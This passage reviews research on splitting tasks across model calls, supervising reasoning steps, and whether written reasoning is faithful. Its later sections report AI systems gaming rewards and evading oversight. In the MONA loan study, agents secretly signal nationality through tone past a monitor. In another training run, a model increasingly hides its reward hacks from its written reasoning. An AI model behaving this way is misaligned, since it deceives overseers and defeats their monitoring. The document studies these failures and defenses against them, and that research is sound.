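Supervising steps can help a developer repair a program, a user catch an error during a run or decide whether to trust a result, and a trainer reward good steps. Reppert and colleagues studied only program repair. They stated that the supervisor in their study was the developer, who always had the correct answer. The study gives good evidence that traces help developers locate faults under these conditions. They did not test whether a researcher who doesn't know if a trial had a placebo could use the same trace to notice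 a wrong verdict.

Knowing the correct answer shows a developer which runs to examine and gives some idea of what the failing step should have produced. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the answer also helps a model find the decisive error in logs of failed tasks. When GPT-4o checked logs from automatically generated systems one step at a time, it found the exact step in 25.5% of cases with the answer and 15.3% without it. Random guessing would have found it in 19%. On longer logs from a hand-built system, the answer did not help, and the same procedure found the step in 7.0% of cases with it and 8.8% without it. Three experts took about 84 hours to label the errors in 184 failures.

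The team expected models to take over the diagnosis eventually, and models have improved at it. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had models map which steps used the results of earlier ones before looking for the error. Their best system found the exact step in 52.7% of the same 184 failures, and in 80.3% of 300 failures from a collection with deliberately planted errors. They also used the diagnoses to write better instructions for an AI agent. Its accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the usual way of learning from its failures.

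However, matching an expert's label does not prove that the labeled step caused the failure. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted failed programming runs from many points and measured how often the agent then succeeded. A sharp fall in the success rate marks the step where the agent went wrong. Only 7 of 188 answers from four OpenAI models named that step, and two of the models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 successful runs. Ought's test with the correct passages is similar in that it changes one step's input and measures the effect on the result. Both methods need some way to recognize a correct result, which someone asking a new research question usually lacks.

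In a small experiment reported in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people looked for errors in step-by-step solutions to arithmetic, factual and logic problems. When the solution divided the problem into subproblems, participants located 90.5% of the planted errors but also reported errors in 20.8% of correct solutions. With an ordinary chain of thought, they located 95.5% of the planted errors and reported errors in 7.7% of correct solutions. Yet 16 participants chose the divided format as the best for critical evaluation, while 6 chose the chain of thought.

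Each person judged each format only once, so a few different answers could have changed these percentages considerably. The experiment also compared ways of presenting reasoning, not programs that run each subtask in a separate context. The solutions averaged about four steps, whereas a trace in ICE can have thousands, and a user would first have to decide which to read.

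## When splitting a task beats a single attempt

When a program that splits a task gives better answers than a single model call, the improvement may come from more computing power, repeated attempts or better tools rather than from the split. Many published comparisons do not control for these differences, and those that do often find that one model working alone does about as well.

### What early splits fixed

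GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic but usually failed when it had to do several operations before writing anything. EleutherAI, an open research group, asked it to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either directly or by rewriting the expression one operation at a time. Writing out the steps raised accuracy from 15.4% to 66.4% on the simplest expressions and from 1.6% to 17.2% on the most deeply nested ones.

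A longer answer also gives a model more computation. To control for this, the researchers padded the direct version with blank tokens until it was as long as the stepwise one. Accuracy on the simplest expressions fell slightly, to 13.9%, so GPT-3 needed the intermediate results, not just more computation. But on word problems, GPT-3 scored 22.5% with worked examples, while guessing would score 20%. The examples probably skipped the hard part, which was working out what to calculate.

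Other early work split tasks to solve different problems. Wu and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI wanted to summarize books too long for GPT-3 to take in. Their model summarized short sections, then summarized the summaries until only one was left. This solved the length problem, but the first summaries can omit a detail that matters only because of a later chapter.

Press and colleagues (2022) studied questions that combine two facts. They defined the compositionality gap as the share of these questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers both subquestions correctly. The gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models grew, but it narrowed when they prompted the model to write out and answer each subquestion first. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and many later ones. Least-to-most prompting, another method from 2022, has a model list simpler subproblems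 and solve them in order, using each answer in the next. It helped with problems longer than the examples in the prompt.

### Accuracy and cost

Most of these gains came from letting the model write intermediate steps, which also happens in a chain of thought. *Select-Then-Decompose* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much separate model calls add. It tested six approaches with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The table averages each approach's scores on four tests of math, coding and reading, and on two versions of a task in which the model writes a story containing the answers to five or ten trivia questions.

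| Approach | Model calls | Math, coding and reading | Trivia stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | One | 48.4% | 49.0% |
| Chain of thought | One | 73.2% | 50.5% |
| Plan, then solve | One | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Alternate reasoning and actions | Several | 69.8% | 62.1% |
| Plan, then do the steps in order | Several | 72.5% | 58.4% |
| Plan, then do independent steps in parallel | Several | 72.1% | 64.1% |

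The parallel approach had the best overall average, but all of its advantage over a chain of thought came from the stories, which makes sense because the trivia questions are unrelated. On the other four tests, separate calls did not help on average, although one approach that used them did best on coding (89.9%, versus 86.2% for a chain of thought). The parallel approach used about four times as many tokens as the single-call approaches.

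Liu and colleagues therefore had a model choose an approach for each question and switch to another if it had low confidence in the result. About 85% of the final answers came from single-call approaches. This method came close to the best accuracy on coding and on questions that combine several documents, while using about a quarter of the average number of tokens. They also found that a larger model improved results more when it carried out the steps than when it planned them.

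### Recursive language models

Decomposition has a clearer advantage when the material is very long. In a recursive language model, the main model never reads the whole input. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, describe a system that works as follows:

1. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The main model receives its length, a short excerpt and instructions for accessing the rest.
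2. The main model writes code that searches the text or cuts it into pieces.
3. The code can call a model on each piece and store the answers in other variables.
4. The main model sees a shortened version of the output. It then writes more code or returns an answer.

A few lines of code can start thousands of subtasks because the calls can sit inside a loop. The called models only answer at depth 1, but at greater depths they can also write code and make their own calls.

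The researchers tested GPT-5 as the main model and used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for most of the calls. One test consisted of questions about collections of computer code, and another required combining facts from a set of 1,000 documents. A third test, OOLONG, required classifying nearly every entry in a long list, and a fourth, OOLONG-Pairs, required comparing nearly every pair of entries.

| System | Code questions | 1,000 documents | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
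|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 with repeated summarizing | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Recursive system without model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive system, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive system, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The version without model calls is the most useful comparison because it can search and cut the text with code but cannot delegate reading. It reached 88.0% on the 1,000 documents, which were far too long for GPT-5 to read directly. Delegation added only about three points, so most of the improvement came from code. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0% when it had the documents in a file.

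On OOLONG, delegating through model calls raised the score from 36.0% to 56.0%, while the average cost per question rose only from $0.37 to $0.43. The text fits within GPT-5's limit, but code alone cannot classify the entries by meaning, so the version without calls had to rely on keywords. A similar cost can still involve more computation, since GPT-5-mini is cheaper per token. The samples were also small, with 50 questions in OOLONG and 20 in OOLONG-Pairs.

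Splitting the task helped less when the main model was weaker at programming. With Qwen3-Coder as the main model, the version without model calls scored higher on the code questions than the version with them (66.0% against 56.0%). Its score on OOLONG fell from 48.0% at depth 1 to 26.0% at depth 2. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and at greater depths the called models made them too.

A small replication, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), found a similar pattern with DeepSeek v3.2. One level of recursion raised its score on OOLONG from 0% to 42.1%. But on a simple search for one phrase in a long text, recursion cut accuracy from 100% to as low as 70% and increased the run time from 3.6 seconds to as much as 344.5. Each condition had a single run of 20 samples.

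### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue more broadly in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that current models are already good enough for the next leap in ability, but people hold them back by using individual model calls badly. Models do poorly on tasks unlike their training, including very long ones. If a model could split such a task into familiar pieces, and if splitting were itself a familiar task, the system could solve problems that no single call could. They expect more progress from training models to split tasks this way than from making models larger.

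The best example is Qwen3-4B, a small model that had to find and reproduce particular passages in a text of a million tokens. As a recursive system, it solved almost none of these problems at first, but it solved all of them after training on much shorter and simpler versions. This shows that a model can learn to split a task in a way that still works on longer texts, though finding passages is an easy task to split.

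LongCoT is a harder test. Its problems consist of linked subproblems that models can solve separately, and its creators found that recursive systems usually did worse than the same model alone. They concluded that splitting up a long text is different from splitting up a task. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, repeated the test on an easier set of about 500 problems:

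| System | Math | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 26.0% | 37.0% | 40.4% | 53.6% | 36.6% | 38.7% |
| Recursive GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 50.0% | 11.0% | 86.7% | 93.0% | 50.6% |
| Recursive GPT-5.2 with hints | 32.0% | 52.0% | 46.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 65.6% |

Without hints, the recursive system did far worse than GPT-5.2 alone on math and computer science. In most of the failures, it tried to solve a subproblem by brute force until the program ran out of time. It also rarely checked the answers its calls returned. Zhang and Khattab then had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the records of these runs and write advice on how to split the problems. With this advice, the system's scores rose in every subject. Similar advice did not help GPT-5.2 working alone, so the improvement required both good advice and a way to run the subtasks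 separately.

This only partially supports the hypothesis. The advice came from failures on the same benchmark, so the final scores are probably too high. The largest gains were in logic and chess, where a program can do much of the solving. In math and computer science, the recursive system with hints beat GPT-5.2 alone by only about six points. The model also needed a description of the problem's structure, so the results do not yet show that it can manage its own reasoning.

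### One agent against a team

An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a search, reading the result and choosing again. A team is several agents with separate contexts. Often one agent splits up the task and another combines the results.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that chain several facts together. They gave both the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens in a chain of thought. Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, the single agent got 41.8% right with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and the best kind of team got 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, they were almost level at 42.6% and 42.3%. Even with equal limits, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote only about half as many thinking tokens alone as it did in a team.

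They explain the result with an inequality from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that a team produces from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer, but they cannot add any that was not in the context. The inequality doesn't settle the matter, because it describes an agent that makes perfect use of everything it sees. It also doesn't cover agents that collect new material. Five agents that each search for papers may find some that one agent would miss.

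Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with a team that worked in sequence, making the context harder to use by replacing some of its tokens with random ones. The single agent did better with 30% of the tokens replaced, the two were close at 50%, and the team did clearly better at 70%. Splitting a task may therefore help when misleading text makes it hard to follow one line of reasoning.

Whether splitting helps also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested four team designs in 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The average effect of using a team instead of one agent was close to zero, but designs ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on planning in the game Minecraft. In the financial tasks, agents could research news and company filings at the same time. In the game, each step depended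 on the last, and teams used much of their budget on messages about things a single agent could look up. On web research, the closest of these tasks to literature review, teams ranged from 35% worse to 9% better than one agent.

It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and say in one place that total tokens were equal, but they also report token budgets 1.6 to 6.2 times as large for the teams. Extra computation could explain some of the teams' gains but not their losses, so the losses are more convincing.

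They also found that teams tended to do worse when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that the advantage of teams shrinks as models improve. However, the threshold comes from a statistical model that explained only 37% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

Tests of newer models show that the benefit of splitting a task depends on a model's habits as well as its ability. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions about files, databases, documents and web pages. Each team had a planner to split up the question, specialists to collect evidence and a verifier to accept or reject each result. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without looking at the data, and using a team raised their accuracy by an average of 23 points at four times the cost. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude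 Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra nearly always looked at the data when working alone. For them, using a team lowered accuracy by five points and cost 1.7 times as much.

Low starting accuracy alone did not predict whether a model would benefit from a team. GPT-5.5 started at 21% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 25%, but a team raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 35 percentage points and Gemini's by less than one. Gemini already looked at the data but often gave up.

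The verifiers approved 87% of the strongest models' wrong answers. The teams also completed more of the steps that the benchmarks expected. For the strongest models, their step-completion score rose by 11 points while accuracy fell by five, so someone judging the work by its visible steps would have preferred the less accurate system.

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar result for machine-learning engineering. One agent did not do significantly worse alone than when it could delegate work, run alongside copies of itself or exchange messages with them.

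### Telling the causes apart

These studies point to four possible reasons for a gain, and each requires a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Shorter context | The same team and single agent, with different limits on context |
| More computation | One agent with the team's full budget |
| Independent attempts | A vote among several complete attempts by one model |
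| Tool use | One agent with the same tools but no calls to other models |

Simulations show the effect of shorter context most clearly. *OrchBench* (2026) varied how much text an agent could hold before it had to compress its notes. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, teams scored 0.302 higher in quality than a single agent. At 128,000 tokens the difference was 0.007, and teams did worse in 82% of the combinations of model and problem. Teams were still clearly ahead on problems with 100 subtasks, where even the larger limit forced the single agent to compress its notes repeatedly. A larger context therefore removes the teams' advantage only on tasks that fit within it.

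Extra computation is harder to rule out as the cause of an improvement because better teams often do more work. In *MULTILOOP* (2026), an automatic process made a team of information-seeking agents more accurate, but the agents under the team's coordinator also took 250 steps per question instead of 152. The improvement could come from the team's new organization, the additional work or both.

Sourati and colleagues required a single GPT-5.5 agent to use a tool before answering, or to make as many calls as the team. Neither change closed more than 37% of its gap with the team. The agent would run one action and then repeat its earlier answer. Extra calls help only if the agent uses them well, and the planner's requests for evidence made that more likely.

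A system that makes several independent attempts at a task should be compared with a majority vote, not a single attempt. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that automatically design teams of agents with a majority vote among five chains of thought. The vote usually did at least as well, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was very hard math with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many of the teams were little more than expensive votes. In 7 of 14 workflows designed by one system, AFlow, a model answered the same prompt three times and a last step combined the answers. But on long tasks such as the million-step puzzle, voting on complete answers is not enough.

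The recursive system without model calls is a good control for tools, but it doesn't separate the other causes. Researchers could separate them by switching each one on and off independently. Sourati and colleagues did this for teams and two other techniques, testing all eight combinations with the same tools and limits. The combined effects were smaller than the sum of the separate ones, which testing one technique at a time would not have shown.

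### When the model chooses the steps

A person can design the steps in advance, or a model can choose them after reading the question. Yang and colleagues note that fixed steps give more consistent results and let people add checks for known weaknesses, but they cannot adapt to unusual questions. A model can fit the steps to each question, but it may skip a necessary step or add irrelevant ones.

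Jwalapuram and colleagues compared the two approaches on a task they built to suit teams of agents. Each problem contained 30 days of share prices and a list of trades, and the task was to identify which investor could have reached a profit or loss target first or last. In their own design, one agent worked out the structure of the problem, others found each investor's prices, and others did the calculations. Ordinary code coordinated the agents and selected the investor.

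With GPT-5, this design got 96.5% of the problems right, while a vote among five attempts got 57.0% at a similar cost. The best automatically designed team gained only six points over the vote, at nearly twice the cost. The first design's gain is one of the largest from decomposition in these studies, but the same people wrote the problems and the solution. The design also relied on code for the final comparison, so the score does not show how much the split contributed by itself. The weaker GPT-4o did not benefit, because it still made mistakes finding prices and calculating with them.

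Automatic designs may improve with training, as Qwen3-4B did. Zhang and Khattab admit that people still split problems better than models do, but they hope recursive systems will come to make decisions that people do not understand but that work much better. They compare such decisions to AlphaGo's 37th move.

A system in which the model writes a new program for every question might be more accurate than one with steps designed by developers, but harder to supervise. Developers who design the steps can decide in advance what a good answer to each one looks like, measure its error rate and tell users which steps fail most often. When the model writes the program, the trace still records each call, but a checker also has to judge whether the model made the right calls, and the trace doesn't show subtasks it left out.

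A mixed design avoids some of this difficulty. People set the main stages, and the model decides how to divide the work within each one. A systematic review already has these stages. The model could choose the search terms and how to split a long paper, while people still required a verdict on every paper and a supporting passage.

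## Rewarding steps, and whether written steps can be believed

A reader who inspects a system's steps learns something about its answer only if those steps produced the answer. A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to support it, and each step of that reasoning might pass a check. Rewarding good steps during training or giving each subquestion its own context could make this less common. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on questions with known answers.

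### Step labels in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision for a language model that reasons in words, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers.

They measured final-answer error, the share of problems that a model got wrong, and trace error, the share of solutions with a correct final answer that still contained at least one wrong step. Trace error leaves out solutions with wrong answers because developers can easily filter those out when they know the right answer, while a wrong step in a solution that reaches the right answer is much harder to catch.

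All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. For outcome supervision, the researchers showed the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They kept the solutions that reached the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. For process supervision, they trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people.

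The researchers also trained reward models, which score a solution after each step. An outcome-supervised reward model learns to predict whether the solution will reach the right answer. A process reward model learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct, so it needs labels for individual steps. People compared each model solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotations, the team had 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions.

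At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions to a problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model:

| Training | Method of choosing a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human steps | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for right answers | Outcome-supervised reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
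| Imitation of human steps | Outcome-supervised reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human steps | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two systems were about equally accurate, but the one that learned only from right answers had many more hidden errors. Someone who graded only the answers would have missed this difference.

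Labeling individual steps by hand added little, however, since the outcome-supervised reward model did about as well as the process reward model. Its scores matched people's judgments of the steps more closely than they matched the final-answer labels it had learned from, probably because a wrong step in arithmetic usually leads to a wrong number, so checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. Uesato and colleagues warned that the effect might be specific to this dataset. It would probably be weaker in literature review, where misreading one trial often leaves the conclusion unchanged.

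The trace error rates are also imprecise because raters disagreed about what counted as a wrong step. For the first system in the table, trace error was 7.9% if two raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough. If people disagree this much about grade-school mathematics, they will probably disagree at least as much about a trial's risk of bias.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, OpenAI, 2023) used harder competition problems and many more labels. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels and used it to choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-supervised reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote.

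In this study, supervising steps did improve final answers. The harder problems and the larger set of labels may both have contributed. But Lightman and colleagues scored only the final answers, so their results don't show how many correct answers rested on bad steps. They also used the reward model to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Using it for training is riskier, because the trained model can learn what the reward model fails to detect.

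### Why DeepSeek set step rewards aside

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes long chains of thought, in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes its forerunner, R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a reward. DeepSeek used simple rules to reward the model for a correct final answer and for using the required format, but did not reward individual steps.

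R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, while DeepSeek-V3, a more conventional model built on the same base, solved 39.2%. R1-Zero also began to check its own work and reconsider earlier steps, although its training did not directly reward either behavior.

The team had tried process reward models early in the project and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the team's reasons. Defining a single step in general reasoning is hard, and so is judging whether an intermediate step is correct. The team thought that using another model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which a system earns high rewards in ways its designers would not want. The judging model also needs retraining, which complicates the whole process.

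These objections apply mainly to training a model on step rewards. They apply less to how Lightman and colleagues used a reward model, because it scored finished solutions, which could no longer be adapted to it.

R1's success also depended on having answers that a rule could check. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. For tasks without a reliable signal, they used examples prepared by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Literature reviews pose a similar problem, since no simple rule can check whether a synthesis of twelve trials is sound.

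### Step checkers in 2026

In autumn 2026, researchers were still building process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. According to *VeriGate* (2026), these scores make it easier to tell which steps deserve credit during training, so models learn more efficiently. The main weakness it describes is that a model trained directly on the scores can exploit the reward model's systematic errors without reasoning any better.

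Another problem is that human step labels are expensive, so developers often estimate a step's value automatically. They have a model complete the solution many times from that step and count how often it reaches the right answer. *PRO-Step* (2026) lists several process reward models built this way. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), developers also estimate step values from eventual outcomes when they train agents, because it is often unclear whether a single action was correct.

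A score like this measures the outcomes a step leads to, not the quality of the step itself. A misleading summary of a trial would get a high score if it often led to conclusions that users accepted. Ought's argument for process supervision was about judging whether each step is good in itself. Many systems that use process reward models therefore provide less of the safety benefit than the term "process reward model" suggests.

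Some process reward models have also worked poorly outside the problems they were trained on. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that these models typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard mathematics datasets. General language models that were simply instructed to criticize a solution step by step did better than the reward models.

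*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) uses instructions of this kind for advanced proofs. The checker splits a proof into minimal deductions and marks each one as verified, open or flawed. It can mark a step as verified only if it has the exact statement of every result the step uses, along with a proof or a precise source. It can mark a step as flawed only if it identifies a specific error. Every other doubtful step stays open. The checker may not repair a weak step by substituting a different argument.

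These rules would also suit research reviews. A reader should respond differently to a claim for which a checker can't find support than to one that the evidence contradicts. The rule against substitution matters because a capable checker may know that a conclusion is true and overlook that the cited study doesn't support it.

Most work on process reward models still concerns formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct. When a system searches for evidence, each step also has to match the passages the system found. *PRO-Step* trains a checker to judge both the logic and the match, and to write out its reasons before giving a verdict. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step checking to biological protocols. Its checker judges every step, identifies the type of any error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol.

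*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* replaces the learned judge with ordinary code that checks whether each step's output has the required form. Such code is harder to fool, but it can check only what a programmer can specify. In a literature review, code could confirm that a quoted sentence appears in the paper, but not whether the sentence supports the claim.

### Approval instead of consequences

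MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") is a training method that rewards a step for an overseer's approval and ignores the step's later consequences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) developed it at Google DeepMind to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up a later one and the system needs both to earn a reward it doesn't deserve.

With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

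r(s, a) + expected future rewards

where r is the immediate reward. With MONA, it learns to maximize

r(s, a) + A(s, a)

where A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but training favors only those plans that the overseer expects to work. If an action would pay off for reasons the overseer cannot see, the agent gets no extra reward for it.

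Farquhar and colleagues tested this on simulated loan applications, using Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Each application took two steps:

1. The agent read the application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. Another model monitored the text and reduced the reward if it found any reference to nationality.
2. The agent saw only its rewritten version and decided whether to approve the loan. It earned a reward if its decision matched the answer in the data.

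The researchers deliberately biased the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent could therefore get more reward by secretly passing the applicant's nationality from the first step to the second.

Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did this through the tone of the summary. In one example, a teacher earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When the applicant was Welsh, which made approval the right answer, the agent wrote that the debt-to-income ratio was "very low". When the researchers changed only the applicant's nationality, from Welsh to English, the agent wrote that the "extremely low margin needs careful consideration".

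Neither summary mentioned nationality, and the monitor's average penalty was below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person reading either summary alone would also have found a fairly ordinary assessment. But when the researchers switched only the nationality on many applications, the agent's performance fell sharply, which showed that nationality was driving its decisions.

With MONA, the first step earned only the reward from the monitor, so training gave the agent no incentive to help the second step, and the overseer didn't have to detect the hidden signal. MONA and the method it was compared with used the same rewards and differed only in whether rewards from the second step affected training on the first. Switching the nationality had almost no effect on the MONA agent's decisions.

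MONA agents scored lower than ordinary agents by the usual measure. They reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and the ordinary agents' extra score came entirely from behavior that the designers wanted to prevent. In another experiment, an agent wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

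The drawback could be more serious where surprising strategies are valuable. Farquhar and colleagues thought AlphaGo's 37th move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because the move's benefit surprised human experts. MONA also needs the overseer's estimates to be reasonably good. In a simple grid game, agents that looked only one step ahead performed less consistently as the researchers made the estimates noisier. Because the dangers from current systems are limited, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training today's models with MONA.

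MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, for example, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns a stored answer. The agent also still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad action is good.

The approval must also be independent of later results. In one version of the loan test, the researchers approved the summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The agent soon learned again to signal nationality through tone. For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues advise against estimating step rewards from later outcomes, which many process reward models do.

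### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

In the loan experiment, the researchers discovered the hidden influence by changing an input and watching the decision. Tests of faithfulness generally work this way, because nobody can yet read a model's actual reasoning directly. Three tests are common:

| Test | What researchers do | Evidence of unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the reasoning off early and ask for the answer | The answer stays the same |
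| Corruption | Insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |
| Bias | Add a misleading hint to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the reasoning doesn't mention it |

The first two tests can be misleading. A model that already knows when a band formed will give the right date without any reasoning, even if its reasoning would have been an honest explanation. A model that notices an inserted mistake and corrects it will also keep its answer, as a careful reasoner should. The bias test gives more direct evidence, because it shows that something missing from the written reasoning affected the answer. But it can detect only the biases researchers think to test.

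### Separate contexts compared with one chain of thought

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, used these tests to compare a chain of thought with decomposition. In their version of decomposition, which they call factored decomposition, the model answers a question as follows:

1. The model reads the question and writes a list of subquestions.
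2. Separate calls answer the subquestions. Each call receives one subquestion but not the original question.
3. The model updates the list, inserting earlier answers into later subquestions where necessary. It repeats this until it has enough information.
4. A final call receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers, and chooses an answer.

For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, one call returns the year The Shins formed (1996), another returns the year Paramore formed (2004), and a final call compares the two.

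The researchers also tested an intermediate method, in which the model writes the same kind of subquestions and answers in a single context. This separates the effect of the format from the effect of isolation. They ran a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, on 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
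|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation (higher means the answer depends on more of the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy after the user suggested a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when "A" was correct in every worked example | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

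Separate contexts gave the most faithful reasoning on almost every measure, but they were less accurate than a chain of thought. With worked examples and no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% of the questions right. A chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points, and separate contexts raised it by 2.1, about a third as much.

The format explains most of the difference in the corruption test. Writing subquestions and answers in one context tripled the share of answers that changed after an inserted mistake. But this format also increased the effect of the user's suggestion. Only separate contexts reduced that effect, because a call that receives a subquestion such as "When was the band Paramore formed?" does not include what the user believes about the original question.

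The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably came from the calls that included the suggestion. One of them could have produced leading subquestions, or the final call could have favored the suggested answer regardless of the subanswers. The same thing could happen in a research tool if a user asks for evidence that a treatment works.

Separate contexts were less accurate than a chain of thought on ordinary questions but more accurate when the user was wrong. Subtracting the losses from the original scores gives about 73% for separate contexts and 65% for a chain of thought. The better method may therefore depend on how often users' questions suggest the answers they hope for.

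The transcripts also showed why accuracy suffered. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without more context, then repeated it instead of rewording it. In other cases, the subanswers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one in its final call without explaining why. A reader could at least see that something was missing in those cases.

The three methods differed little on the other bias test, in which "A" was the correct choice in every worked example. The researchers thought the 2.1-point gain was probably noise.

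This study used one 2023 model and multiple-choice questions, so its figures may not apply to newer models trained to write long chains of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought further training might also change the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness. The protection from bias is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what each call receives and not on the model's abilities.

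### Training on written reasoning

Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. Google's model safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) analyzes a small training run, not part of any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the course of training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model failed to mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Someone monitoring the run by searching for suspicious terms would have thought the model's behavior was improving when it was getting worse.

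In a similar run, Google hid the reasoning from the training signal, and the model kept mentioning its reward hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This is fairly good evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs.

Companies sometimes train on written reasoning by accident. According to *anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the cot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes. The post argues that this makes it harder to trust the model's written reasoning as a guide to its intentions.

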